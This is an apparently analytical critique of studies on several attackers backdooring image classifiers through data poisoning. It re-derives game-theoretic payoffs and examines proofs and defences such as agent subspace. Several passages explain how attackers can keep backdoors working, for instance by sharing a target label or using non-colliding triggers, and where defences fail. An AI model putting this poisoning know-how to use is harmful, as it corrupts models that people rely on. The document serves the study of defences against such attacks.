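An attacker who suspects that it has rivals might respond by poisoning more data. Datta and colleagues tested this with five attackers. On MNIST, the first attacker had an ASR of 13.3% when everyone's poison rate was 0.2. When it alone raised its rate to 0.4, its ASR rose to 98.3%. When all five raised their rates to 0.9, each had an ASR of about 3%. On CIFAR-10, the first attacker's ASR was 53.3% when it alone doubled its rate, but 7.2% when all five escalated. They call the result of everyone escalating "mutually assured destruction" and argue that attackers couldn't easily agree to avoid it, because each would gain by breaking the agreement.

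That is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player does better by escalating whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back. To show that a game has this structure, an experimenter has to compare the same two strategies throughout. The published results use 0.4 when one attacker escalates and 0.9 when all of them do. These are the first attacker's ASRs on MNIST, with the gaps filled in as question marks:

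| First attacker's poison rate | Other four at 0.2 | Other four at 0.4 | Other four at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3 | ? | ? |
| 0.4 | 98.3 | ? | ? |
| 0.9 | ? | ? | 2.7 |

Escalation is a dominant strategy only if it gives an attacker a higher payoff in every column, and no column has results for both 0.2 and 0.9. The most important missing result, at the top right, is for an attacker who stays at 0.2 while the other four use 0.9. If that attacker gets less than 2.7%, it should join them. If it gets more, which wouldn't take much, it should hold back, and the game is closer to chicken, in which a player wants to escalate only when the others don't.

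The table also leaves out cases in which only some of the others escalate. If the five attackers are interchangeable and can choose only 0.2 or 0.9, an attacker's payoff depends on its own rate and on how many of the other four escalate. That makes ten payoffs, and Datta and colleagues measured two of them.

It's also unclear why the lone escalator was so successful. At a poison rate of 0.4, it had poisoned 4.8% of the joint dataset. In the game with two attackers, each had poisoned 6%, yet their ASRs on MNIST were only 55.0% and 51.1%. So the number of poisoned images can't explain the escalator's ASR of 98.3% against four rivals. But its trigger now changed at least four times as many pixels as before, so the result may be due more to a conspicuous trigger than to the amount of poison.

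The outcome when everyone escalates is also odd. If the five attackers shared a target label, more than half of the joint dataset consisted of very noisy images labelled "2", and one would expect a model to learn to label noise as "2". Datta and Shadbolt found this in a similar game a year later, where five attackers with a common label and even denser triggers averaged 98% ASR. Either the attackers in the 2021 run had different labels or something else about the experiment differed. In any case, escalating could lower the collective ASR only slightly, because it was already close to chance with all five at 0.2.

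In 2022 Datta and Shadbolt ran a larger test that kept trigger size separate from poison rate. They started with a hundred attackers at a poison rate of 0.15, raised a growing share of them to 0.55, and then repeated the process from 0.55 to 0.95. Escalation changed how success was distributed among the attackers but not the collective ASR. The middle half of the individual ASRs was closer together when 80% of the attackers had moved to 0.55, then spread out again once all of them had.

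This looks like a contest over a fixed total. An attacker may gain by escalating, but only by taking from other attackers, and if everyone escalates, the average attacker is no worse off than before. So this would be a prisoner's dilemma only if escalating had some downside not counted in these payoffs, such as a greater risk of discovery.

### A hundred attackers with one label

Coordinating on target labels had a much larger effect. Datta and Shadbolt gave a hundred attackers random triggers that replaced about 55% of the pixels and varied only how many of them targeted the same label. The last column is the result of a simple rule and doesn't come from their paper.

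| Target labels of the 100 attackers | Collective ASR (%) | Prediction of the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels, 20 attackers each | 20.4 ± 15.8 | 20 |
| 40 attackers on "deer", 20 on each of three others | 30.8 ± 24.8 | 28 |
| All on "deer" | 99.8 ± 1.6 | 100 |

Under this rule, the network detects random noise but can't distinguish one attacker's noise from another's. It gives noisy images each label as often as the attackers used that label in training. If a share *s* of the attackers wants a label, each of them has an ASR of *s*, and the collective ASR is the sum of *s*² over all labels. In the middle row this is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28.

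Three numbers are weak evidence for a rule, but the rule also accounts for most of the earlier results with a hundred attackers. Those attackers' labels were spread over all ten classes, so the rule predicts 10%. The measured values were between 12.1% and 12.6% on three of the four datasets, but 27.5% on MNIST, which doesn't fit the rule.

If the rule is right, the 99.8% comes from one backdoor rather than a hundred separate ones, because the model has learned to label any random noise "deer" and each attacker's trigger counts as random noise. Datta and Shadbolt give a similar explanation, that the triggers overlap and the model learns what they have in common. Two random triggers that each cover 55% of the pixels overlap on about 30% of the image.

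The 2021 experiments point the same way, although the effect was smaller. On CIFAR-10, two attackers averaged 52.5% with a shared label and 37.6% with different ones, and four attackers averaged 48.5% and 19.7%. Shared labels also did better on MNIST. The explanation Datta and colleagues gave at the time doesn't fully account for these results. They said that attackers who share a label dilute one another because each trigger becomes just one of many features of that class. That might explain why these attackers did worse than a lone attacker, but not why attackers with different labels did worse still.

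A common label is useful only to attackers who don't care which label they get. An attacker who wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign gains nothing when the model classifies it as a yield sign, even if the ASR for "yield" is 99.8%. The payoff formula doesn't reflect this because it counts success at whatever label the attacker has chosen.

### Two theorems about backfiring

Datta and Shadbolt offer two main theorems, each with a proof sketch, to explain why attackers fail together. According to the first, the model's label for a triggered image becomes uniformly random as the number of attackers grows without limit. With *K* classes, each attacker's ASR would then approach 1/*K*, which is 10% in all of these experiments.

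In this argument, a triggered image is its clean content plus a perturbation, and the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, splits into a part for each. With unlimited attackers, the perturbations taken together are random, so the changes they cause in the network are random too, as is the network's response to a trigger.

Two of these steps don't hold. The loss splits in the linear model that Datta and Shadbolt use for a supporting lemma, but it generally doesn't in a deep network. The other step treats "random" as if it meant "uniform", but a die that lands on six 90% of the time is also random. Their lemma establishes only that adding a perturbation to a random variable gives another random variable, not what distribution the new variable has.

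The argument also doesn't depend on the attackers wanting different labels. It should therefore apply equally to a hundred attackers who all want "deer", yet their ASR was 99.8%. The finite number of attackers can't explain this, because with the same kind of trigger the ASR for a common label moved further from 10% as attackers were added, rising from 93.7% with five to 99.8% with a hundred.

The spread of ASRs across attackers is also a problem for the theorem. If the model drew an independent random label for every triggered image, attackers' ASRs would differ only by chance. With a hundred attackers on CIFAR-10, each had roughly a hundred test images, so the standard deviation should have been about 3 points, but the reported figure is 14.0. Some triggers must have pushed images towards their attacker's chosen label and others away from it.

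A weaker claim fits better, namely that each trigger may have a fairly consistent effect that is unrelated to the target its owner chose. If a trigger always makes the model answer "frog", its owner's ASR is 100% if the target is "frog" and 0% otherwise. Averaged over many attackers with random targets, the ASR is still about 10%.

Datta and Shadbolt also call 1/*K* a lower bound, but five attackers with five different labels averaged only 6.6% in one of their games. A model that labelled every triggered image correctly would have scored about 10%, because Datta and Shadbolt count images that already belong to the target class. The lower score means that the model gave triggered images their attackers' target labels less often than correct labelling would have. The model labelled just 13.4% of triggered images correctly, so at least four in five got a label that was neither correct nor the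 attacker's target.

The 2021 values below 10%, such as the 5.1% for a hundred attackers on MNIST, may simply result from how Datta and colleagues calculated ASR. They define it there as a misclassification rate, which suggests that they left out images of the target class. If so, a model that ignored triggers would score close to zero.

### Triggers that are far apart

Datta and Shadbolt found that a hundred attackers with five target labels did worse when their triggers were nearly orthogonal, meaning that a standard measure of similarity between them was close to zero. The collective ASR was 10.0%, half of what it was with random triggers. If attackers fail because their triggers look alike, making the triggers so different should have raised the ASR.

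This is the value that the first theorem predicts, but it came about in a different way. The model labelled 58.2% of the triggered images correctly, whereas random labelling would give 10%. Since a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class, correct answers alone contributed about 5.8 points to the ASR. The other 41.8% of images were errors, and if these were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes they contributed

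0.9 × 41.8 / 9 = 4.2 points.

Together that makes 10.0%. The triggers made images harder to recognise without steering them towards anything.

The orthogonal triggers may simply have been weak. Competition probably wasn't the reason they did poorly, because there was no conflict over labels when all hundred attackers wanted "deer", yet the collective ASR was still only 23.8%, compared with 99.8% for random triggers. Pixel values can't be negative, so two patterns are exactly orthogonal only if no pixel is above zero in both. If the reported distances refer to the finished patterns, pushing the triggers apart also limited each one to changing a small part of the image. Datta and Shadbolt checked that their random triggers worked for a lone attacker, and the same check on the orthogonal ones would settle the question.

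### Is there room for every backdoor?

The second theorem is about space. Each backdoor needs some part of the network, and a network of fixed size has only so many parts to spare. Training adds a backdoor if this reduces the total loss over the joint dataset:

clean loss after + poisoned loss after < clean loss before + poisoned loss before.

With many attackers, each one contributes a small share of the examples, so learning a separate backdoor for any one of them reduces the total loss only slightly. Training favours changes that reduce the loss for several attackers at once. This part of the argument is plausible, and it explains why common labels help and why an attacker who escalates alone might win. However, Datta and Shadbolt infer from their experiments, rather than derive, that the number of backdoors in the network stays far below the number of attackers.

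The same experiments give little evidence that networks run out of capacity for backdoors. A larger network should hold more backdoors, but the collective ASR fell below 40% with as few as five attackers regardless of network size. Datta and Shadbolt also cite earlier research in which one backdoor took up only 0.05% of a network, a rate at which a hundred backdoors would take up 5%.

A supporting lemma asks how much poison an attacker needs if it relies on quantity alone. It assumes that adding a backdoor costs as much on a clean image as it gains on a poisoned one. If the trigger covers a share *e* of the image, *P* is the number of poisoned images and *C* the number of all others, the condition becomes

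(2*e* − 1) × *P* > *C*.

Datta and Shadbolt set *e* to one half and conclude that *P* must be more than twice *C*. But when *e* is one half, the left side is zero, so no amount of poison is enough. Their conclusion follows from *e* = ¾ instead. The assumption that losses and gains are equal is a more serious problem, because their own lone attacker succeeded 89.8% of the time with 0.44% of the data. Backdoors work because a network can learn a trigger with almost no loss of performance on clean images.

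As further evidence, Datta and Shadbolt compared the weights of small networks after training. The networks trained with several attackers had similar weights, however many attackers there were, and differed from the network trained with one. Datta and Shadbolt infer that the networks learned few separate backdoors. That may well be right, but a network that had learned one general response to noise would give the same result, so lack of space isn't the only possible reason.

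### Attackers who don't collide

If the number of attackers alone caused backfiring, no choice of trigger could prevent it. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers in federated learning who have different target labels and don't know about one another. When they used existing attacks, the same kind of conflict arose, and only the dominant attacker got a working backdoor into the shared model.

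They traced it to the way the network represents triggered images. Triggered images from different attackers ended up close together in the network's internal feature space and far from ordinary images of any target class. The attackers therefore needed largely the same neurons to produce different labels.

Li, Zhao and colleagues then designed an attack that gives triggered images features like those of ordinary images in the target class. Each class already has its own region in the feature space, so triggered images from attackers with different targets no longer overlap. They report an average ASR above 97% without collusion, and still above 90% after 900 rounds of training.

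These attackers had advantages that those in the Oxford games lacked. A participant in federated learning controls its own training and regularly receives the latest shared model, which it can use to refine its trigger. Someone who hands over a dataset once has neither advantage. The result shows that one network can hold several rival backdoors at once, but attackers in a one-shot game might not do as well. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) also describes an attack with several triggers and targets in which each trigger activates its own backdoor independently.

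Li, He and colleagues found, however, that certain triggers, even at as little as 0.2% or 0.5% of the data, could overwrite others. When attackers poisoned the data one after another, one trigger sometimes activated another's backdoor. An attacker's payoff therefore depends on which triggers its rivals use, and a payoff measured with random-pixel triggers applies only to attackers who use similar ones.

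Datta and Shadbolt conclude that existing models may not need much defence against multiple attackers, because backfiring already protects them. That protection lasts only while attackers choose triggers that interfere with each other, and an attacker who expects rivals has good reason to look for a trigger that doesn't.

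## Measuring what architecture and defence change

Nearly all the payoffs so far come from one network, ResNet-18, trained without a defence. The defender can change both the network and the training method. To measure how a change affects the payoffs, an experimenter keeps the poisoned data fixed, retrains with the new network or method, and tests the attackers' triggers again.

### Ten networks

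Datta and Shadbolt trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without a defence. The smallest was a convolutional network, the largest was VGG-11, and the other eight were ResNets of various depths and widths. The number of attackers ranged from one to a thousand, and each had a random trigger and a random target label.

Datta and Shadbolt found that larger networks had lower attack success rates (ASRs) against a single attacker. With five attackers, the collective ASR was below 40% on every network and varied little between them. The paper shows these results as curves without exact values, so a payoff matrix can't use them directly as entries.

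The result for a single attacker is the opposite of what a shortage of space would predict, and the amount of poison may explain why. The default in these experiments was 0.44% of the joint dataset per attacker, but a thousand attackers at that rate would need 440% of the data. If Datta and Shadbolt kept the rate constant as the number of attackers changed, as they say they did, each attacker had only about 26 poisoned images. The comparison would then measure how readily each network learns a pattern from 26 examples, and a large network could do badly at that but still learn the trigger from a few hundred.

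A defender choosing a network would also want to know its clean accuracy, which the game paper doesn't report for each network. In their follow-up, Datta and Shadbolt report that the smallest network reached a validation accuracy of 92–93% after about 30 epochs (passes through the training data). They give the same figures for ResNet-18, which has 711 times as many parameters, so they may have copied the sentence by mistake.

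### When every column looks the same

If the ten networks give the same ASR against everything the attackers might try, the payoff matrix has ten identical columns. If ResNet-18 is part of an equilibrium, the defender can replace it with VGG-11 without losing anything, and the attackers have no new reason to switch, so the new profile is also an equilibrium. The same is true of any random mixture of the ten networks. All these equilibria have the same value, so the game predicts how well the attackers will do but gives the defender no reason to prefer one network. The defender would have to choose based on clean accuracy or the cost of training.

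Measured columns rarely match exactly, and software that solves the matrix will pick whichever network happened to score lowest. If all ten networks have a true ASR of 20%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of the ten measurements will average about 12%, though that network is no better than the others. Differences no larger than the measurement error should count as ties.

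Two networks can also tie against one attack and differ against another. Datta and Shadbolt compared networks only against random triggers with random labels. These invented ASRs show what that could miss:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| **Random labels** | 20 | 20 |
| **Common label** | 95 | 60 |

On either network the attackers do better with a common label, and against a common label the large network is 35 points better than the other. An experimenter who measures only the top row would wrongly conclude that the choice of network doesn't matter.

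### The missing combinations

In the game paper, Datta and Shadbolt defined a joint choice of architecture *r* and defence *s*, but their experiments varied only one at a time. They tested ten networks with no defence, and four defences on ResNet-18, which covers 14 of the 50 pairs. These 14 results shouldn't be combined in one matrix, because the defender supplied 20% of the data in the comparison of networks and 80% in the comparison of defences.

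One could try to estimate the other 36 pairs by assuming that the two effects add up:

ASR(*r*, *s*) ≈ ASR(*r*, none) + ASR(ResNet-18, *s*) − ASR(ResNet-18, none).

Suppose ResNet-18 has an ASR of 30% without a defence and 5% with one, and a larger network has an ASR of 20% without the defence. The formula then predicts that the larger network's ASR with the defence is 20 + 5 − 30 = −5%, which is impossible. Another reason to expect the effects not to add up is that two of the four defences look for poison in the network's internal features, so they may work better on some networks than on others.

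The follow-up comes closer to varying both architecture and defence, because Datta and Shadbolt ran their defences on the smallest network and on ResNet-50. They report that their new method did well on both networks, though other methods were sometimes slightly ahead.

### Four defences designed for a single attacker

The four defences in the game paper date from 2018 to 2021, so their results may not reflect the best defences available in 2026.

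Data augmentation alters the training images. Datta and Shadbolt used a version called CutMix, which cuts a rectangle out of one image, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If the rectangle contains part of a trigger, the model trains on that pattern with a label that is only partly the attacker's. If it covers part of a trigger, the model trains on the target label with an incomplete pattern. Both cases weaken the link between trigger and label.

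In backdoor adversarial training, the defender adds its own triggers to some of its images but keeps the correct labels, so the model learns to ignore such patterns. Datta and Shadbolt gave the defender 20 random triggers and set aside half of its data for them.

Spectral signatures is a method for finding and deleting poisoned images. The defender trains a network on all the data and records *h*(*x*), the list of numbers with which the network represents image *x* internally. For each class, it then computes the average representation *h̄* and the direction *v* in which the representations vary most. Each image gets the score

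((*h*(*x*) − *h̄*) · *v*)²,

which is large if the image lies far from the average in that direction. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again. This works if the poisoned images form a group of their own, because the direction of greatest variation then tends to run from the clean images to the poisoned ones.

Activation clustering uses the same kind of internal representation. The defender reduces the representations to fewer dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. To check a suspicious cluster, the defender trains a new network without that cluster's images, then uses it to classify them. If most of the predictions match the images' labels, the cluster is probably clean. If the network puts most of the images in another class, the defender deletes the cluster.

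Both deletion methods suit a class with one group of poisoned images. If three attackers all target the label "deer", their images may form three groups, which may not lie in one direction or fit into one cluster.

The number of deleted images also matters. For spectral signatures, Datta and Shadbolt deleted the 5 highest-scoring images when there was one attacker and the 500 highest-scoring when there were a hundred. Each attacker had 66 poisoned images, so a lone attacker would have kept at least 61. In another of their experiments, five poisoned images were enough for a weak backdoor, so the spectral signatures experiment is a weak test of the method.

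### How a defence can help the attackers

Datta and Shadbolt report that some of these defences counteract backfiring and raise the collective ASR. They saw this with both ordinary poisoning and a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons only images already in the target class and distorts them so that the model relies on the trigger. They don't give exact values for this comparison.

One possible cause is that a deletion method removes an attacker's rivals. In the game with five attackers and five different labels, the collective ASR without a defence was only 6.6%, while a lone attacker with a similar trigger and slightly less poison had an ASR of 89.8%. If a defence deleted all the poison of four attackers and missed the fifth, that attacker might reach about 90%. The collective ASR would then be at least 90/5 = 18%, nearly three times the rate without a defence, so by this measure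 deleting four-fifths of the poison would leave the defender worse off.

Backdoor adversarial training also raised the collective ASR in one of the games with five attackers, even though it deletes no training data. The averages below are calculated from the individual results in the game paper, where each trigger had ε = 0.55. All values are percentages.

| Target labels | Random triggers: no defence | Random triggers: defence | Orthogonal triggers: no defence | Orthogonal triggers: defence |
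|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 6.6 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Two the same | 20.5 | 18.1 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| All the same | 93.7 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 8.8 |

The defence helped most where the attackers had been most successful. When they all used random triggers and the same label, it lowered their collective ASR by 66 points. This fits the idea that the undefended model had learned to label all random noise "deer", because the defender's correctly labelled noise contradicts that.

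The increase in the top row comes mostly from one attacker, whose ASR rose from 9.9% to 47.5%. The same attacker also had the highest ASR against the defence in the other two games with random triggers, at 38.4% and 51.7%. Its target label was "frog" in two of the games and "deer" in the third, but its trigger was the same each time, so the defence may have failed against that particular pattern. Other random triggers might give quite different averages, which could be tested by repeating the games with new ones.

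Datta and Shadbolt chose backdoor adversarial training as the only defence in their payoff matrix because they considered it the weakest of the four. It isn't clear how much data the defender had for it, because the defender's share of the joint dataset in these games is 10% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. Half of that share was set aside for triggers, so the defence could have used 5% or 25% of all the data.

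The four defences did better in the follow-up. Datta and Shadbolt tested them on the smallest network with two, five and ten attackers, and all four lowered the collective ASR at every attacker count. With ten attackers, it fell from 21.0% to between 3.7% and 10.1%.

The two papers may disagree partly because their undefended ASRs differed. An ASR of 21% could fall substantially, whereas a hundred attackers on ResNet-18 averaged about 12% without a defence, which is so close to chance that a small disturbance could easily raise it. Datta and colleagues found something similar in 2021 with data augmentation, which cut a lone attacker's ASR from 92.5% to 45.8%. With ten attackers, however, the collective ASR was 14.3% with the defence and 12.7% without, a difference small enough to be noise.

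### Two defences designed for several attackers

Datta and colleagues proposed two defences that account for several contributors. In one, agent augmentation, the defender simulates additional attackers. In their experiments, the defender supplied 40% of the joint dataset and divided 60% of that share among the simulated attackers. Each simulated attacker had its own random trigger but, unlike real attackers, kept the correct labels.

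The other method, agent indexing, is a defence that answers each contributor with a model trained on everyone else's data. The table gives the collective ASR on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attackers | No defence | Data augmentation | Agent augmentation | Agent indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5 (92.6) | 45.8 (84.5) | 7.4 (78.9) | 4.5 (87.6) |
| 5 | 22.3 (88.6) | 17.8 (82.0) | 6.5 (78.5) | 3.7 (89.4) |
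| 10 | 12.7 (79.2) | 14.3 (78.9) | 5.2 (76.2) | 2.1 (85.3) |
| 100 | 9.3 (74.5) | 7.8 (72.7) | 3.1 (71.0) | 2.2 (82.1) |

Agent augmentation nearly eliminated even a lone attacker's backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by 13.7 points. Datta and colleagues attribute the defence's success to the backfiring effect, but this is doubtful because the simulated attackers don't compete for a label. They teach the model to ignore random pixels when classifying an image, as backdoor adversarial training does.

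In the follow-up, Datta and Shadbolt describe the two methods as similar and say they differ mainly in the number of triggers, 200 for agent augmentation and 20 for backdoor adversarial training. With five attackers, the collective ASR was 7.5% for agent augmentation and 7.7% for backdoor adversarial training, so the extra triggers made almost no difference. With two attackers they helped more, lowering the ASR from 10.0% to 6.0%.

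Both methods had an advantage in these tests because the defender and the attackers all used random pixels as triggers. A model that has learned to ignore random pixels may still respond to a yellow square on a stop sign. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would need to simulate many kinds, and the experiments don't show how well that works.

Agent indexing makes no assumption about the trigger, but it works only if the defender knows who is asking for each prediction. Datta and colleagues add that the defender must know the number of contributors in advance and that it must be hard for new contributors to sign up.

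Even knowing who submitted an input may not be enough, because the submitter may not be the attacker. For example, an attacker might poison a street-sign dataset and then put a sticker on a real stop sign. A passing car sends the picture to the model, so the defender would pick the model trained without the car owner's data, if the owner contributed any. That model was still trained on the attacker's poison. Agent indexing therefore suits systems where attackers submit their own triggered inputs, such as a spam filter with access to the sender's identity.

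For cases where the defender doesn't know who submitted the input, Datta and colleagues suggest comparing the input with each contributor's data and leaving out the contributor whose data is most similar. They didn't test this. A defender who can recognise a trigger well enough to identify its owner could also reject the input, so it is unclear why the defender would need a special model.

### Agent subspace

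Removing the need to identify whoever asks is the main attraction of agent subspace, the new method in the follow-up. Datta and Shadbolt again train one set of weights per contributor on everybody else's data. This time all the sets start from the same values and train in parallel, with a penalty for drifting apart. The loss for the weights θᵢ is

Lᵢ = error on everyone's data except contributor *i*'s + β × average distance between θᵢ and the other sets,

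where the distance depends on the angle between the two sets of weights and β is 0.05. The result is a region of weights that all classify the training data fairly well, which they call a compressed low-loss subspace. To make a prediction, the defender uses the average of the weights or combines the predictions of 1,000 points sampled from the region. It needs to know who contributed which data during training, but not who is asking.

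This table gives the results for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists the percentages for two, five and ten attackers.

| Defence | Collective ASR | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 / 28.5 / 21.0 | 12.5 / 13.5 / 11.5 |
| Data augmentation | 12.8 / 11.0 / 10.1 | 4.7 / 52.6 / 44.0 |
| Backdoor adversarial training | 10.0 / 7.7 / 9.9 | 37.5 / 41.5 / 8.5 |
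| Spectral signatures | 0.0 / 0.1 / 3.7 | 9.3 / 10.6 / 10.9 |
| Activation clustering | 10.7 / 9.4 / 9.1 | 43.0 / 45.0 / 44.8 |
| Agent augmentation | 6.0 / 7.5 / 10.0 | 24.5 / 36.5 / 34.9 |
| Agent indexing | 5.5 / 9.0 / 10.4 | 32.0 / 49.5 / 55.8 |
| Agent subspace | 5.1 / 3.4 / 10.1 | 48.5 / 55.0 / 62.9 |

With ten attackers, five of the seven defences have an ASR within half a point of 10%. That is what a model scores when the trigger doesn't steer it towards any label, so the right-hand column says more about which defence to choose. Agent subspace comes first there for every number of attackers. (The 4.7% for data augmentation with two attackers is so far out of line that it may be a misprint for 46.5%.)

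Spectral signatures looks like the best defence on ASR alone, but deleting poisoned images can't explain its result. At the stated settings, ten attackers together poisoned 21,600 images, or 36% of the joint dataset, and Datta and Shadbolt deleted only the 50 images with the highest scores. As with the deep ensembles, the network may have stopped working properly and given nearly every image the same label, in this case one that few attackers were targeting.

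The evidence for agent subspace also has gaps. Datta and Shadbolt trained it for 5,000 epochs, whereas they say the ordinary training runs converged after about 30. Some of its lead over agent indexing may come from the extra training. Agent subspace also did worse than activation clustering in a separate test with sparse triggers and little poison, labelling 50.0% of triggered images correctly compared with 53.2%.

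It is also unclear why averaging the weights should weaken a backdoor. With ten contributors, nine of the ten sets of weights are trained on any given attacker's poison, so most of the sets being averaged could contain the backdoor. Datta and Shadbolt offer a proof sketch for a linear model and two sets of weights, only one of which has a given backdoor. This matches the case of two attackers, but with more attackers, the sets trained on the poison outnumber the one that isn't.

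The further experiments are more informative than the proof. With ten attackers, the share of triggered images labelled correctly fell from 62.9% to 14.9% when the sets of weights started from different random values, and to 14.7% when training pushed them apart. When each set trained only on its own contributor's data, the share was 45.8%. Keeping the weights close together matters most, which makes sense because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights then produces a network that doesn't work.

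### Trading accuracy against attack success

The follow-up's tables measure accuracy only on triggered images, so they don't show what the defences cost on ordinary ones. The 2021 results do. Let *w* be the weight the defender puts on clean accuracy *A*, with the rest on resisting attacks:

payoff = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − ASR).

With the CIFAR-10 results for five attackers, the payoffs in per cent are:

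| | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4 | 83.2 | 85.9 |
| Agent augmentation | 89.8 | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| Agent indexing | 94.6 | 92.9 | 91.1 |

Agent augmentation lowers the ASR by 22.3 − 6.5 = 15.8 points and clean accuracy by 88.6 − 78.5 = 10.1 points. It beats no defence if

(1 − *w*) × 15.8 > *w* × 10.1,

which means that *w* must be below 15.8/25.9 ≈ 0.61. Data augmentation (17.8% ASR, 82.0% clean accuracy) is never the best choice. It beats no defence only if *w* is below about 0.41, and there agent augmentation is better still.

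Under the harm formula from the discussion of payoffs, a weight of 0.61 means that when one input in a thousand carries a trigger, agent augmentation reduces expected harm only if a successful attack is at least 640 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. That may well be true for a face-recognition lock on a bank vault, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

The threshold for *w* is 0.86 with one attacker, 0.71 with ten and 0.64 with a hundred, so a defender whose *w* is below 0.6 would choose agent augmentation over no defence in all four cases.

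The threshold also depends on which measurement of the undefended game one uses. With the 12.7% from the other experiment by Datta and colleagues in place of 22.3%, agent augmentation lowers the ASR by only 6.2 points and the threshold drops to 0.38. A defender with *w* = 0.5 should then not use agent augmentation.

Agent indexing has both the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy, so it is the best choice at every value of *w*. If the measurements are right, a defender who can identify contributors at test time and has the resources for five models does not have to give up clean accuracy to get a lower ASR.

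There is some reason to doubt them. With a hundred attackers, each contributes 0.6% of the joint dataset, so every model in agent indexing trains on 99.4% of the undefended model's data and should have almost the same clean accuracy. Datta and colleagues report 82.1% for indexing and 74.5% for the undefended model on CIFAR-10, and 88.5% and 68.1% on MNIST. Removing so little data can hardly improve accuracy by 8 or 20 points. Either the two accuracies come from different test conditions or accuracy varies a great deal between training runs. In both cases, the 10-point loss of clean accuracy that sets the threshold for agent augmentation is uncertain too.

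## Finding the equilibrium in a measured payoff matrix

An experimenter who has measured enough payoffs can find an equilibrium mostly by comparing numbers within rows and columns. Datta and Shadbolt ran games with five attackers, without a defence and with backdoor adversarial training, which teaches the model to ignore triggers the defender has made. Those games give a matrix small enough to solve by hand, and its solution differs from the equilibrium they published.

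### A matrix with six rows

Datta and Shadbolt set the perturbation rate ε to 0.55 and combined two kinds of trigger with three arrangements of target labels. They ran each combination with and without the defence, making 12 games. The payoff matrix contains the games' collective attack success rates (ASRs) as percentages, the same averages as in the comparison of defences.

| Attackers' choice | No defence | Defence | Lower of the two |
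|---|---|---|---|
| **Random triggers, all labels different** | 6.6 | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| **Random triggers, two labels the same** | 20.5 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| **Random triggers, all labels the same** | 93.7 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| **Orthogonal triggers, all labels different** | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| **Orthogonal triggers, two labels the same** | 11.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| **Orthogonal triggers, all labels the same** | 14.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
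| **Highest in the column** | 93.7 | 27.4 | |

For now, the attackers count as one team that picks a row to maximize collective ASR. The defender picks a column to minimize it, and its payoff is 100 minus the matrix entry.

Datta and Shadbolt also ran the undefended games at ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.95. They report no matching games with the defence, so those rows would have only one entry each. Completing the rows could raise the ASR the attackers can guarantee but not lower it, because the attackers can ignore a row that doesn't help them. Similarly, adding more defences could lower that ASR but not raise it.

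### Solving the matrix

The defender compares the two entries in each row. If the attackers use random triggers and different labels, the defender does better without the defence, because the collective ASR is 6.6% without it and 15.4% with it. In the other five rows the defender does better with the defence, so the defender has no dominant strategy.

The attackers compare the entries in each column. The highest entry is 93.7 without the defence and 27.4 with it, and both are in the row for random triggers with a common label. That row is therefore a dominant strategy for the attackers' team. It beats the next best row by 73.2 points without the defence and by 9.3 points with it.

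A defender who works this out will expect a common label and choose the defence, which reduces the entry from 93.7 to 27.4. The resulting cell is a saddle point because 27.4 is the highest entry in its column and the lowest in its row. The payoffs are (27.4, 72.6).

This matrix has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. Every other row gives the attackers a lower payoff whatever the defender does, so they never play one in equilibrium. Against the remaining row, the defender does worse with the defence off, so it always leaves the defence on.

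The last column and bottom row of the table give a second way to find the equilibrium. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) describes a maxmin strategy as one that maximises a player's own minimum payoff, and a minmax strategy as one that minimises the opponent's maximum payoff. The attackers' highest row minimum is 27.4, and their lowest column maximum is also 27.4. In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest row minimum can never exceed the lowest column maximum. When the two are equal, the maxmin and minmax strategies form an equilibrium.

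This equality also means that modelling the choices as simultaneous does not affect the outcome in this matrix. It would be 27.4 whether the attackers had to reveal their row first or the defender had to announce the defence first. A defender who inferred the attackers' strategy from the joint dataset would therefore gain nothing.

The solution also depends little on how the defender values the outcomes. The attackers' row is dominant regardless of the defender's payoffs, so changing those payoffs can change only the defender's response to that row. If the defence also lowers clean accuracy, it remains the better choice unless the defender considers that loss as bad as 66.3 points of collective ASR. A defender who cares about the most successful attacker would also use the defence, because it lowers the maximum ASR from 97.6% to 51.7%.

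The individual results show why attackers who don't mind which label they get might accept this arrangement. Against the defence, all five did better with a common label than with different labels:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different labels** | 9.8 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| **Common label** | 26.7 | 31.7 | 12.9 | 51.7 | 13.9 |

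The gains are uneven, and attackers 3 and 5 end up just above the 10% that random labelling would give them. But no attacker would do worse than in the game where all labels differ.

### The published equilibrium

Datta and Shadbolt reach a different conclusion. They call the defence the defender's dominant strategy and report a Nash equilibrium of (20.3, 79.7), in which the attackers use random triggers. They add that attackers who can coordinate on both random triggers and a common label could reach an "optimal payoff" of (27.4, 72.6). This is the saddle point of the six-row matrix, but they treat it as better than equilibrium and available only to attackers who coordinate.

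The number 20.3 isn't the result of any game they ran. It is the average of the three defended games with random triggers:

(15.4 + 18.1 + 27.4) / 3 = 20.3.

It comes from a payoff matrix near the end of their appendix, whose entries are each averaged over several games. Its collective ASRs are below in per cent, each with the rows of the six-row matrix that it combines.

| Published row | No defence | Defence | Rows combined |
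|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0.55** | 26.2 | 13.7 | All six |
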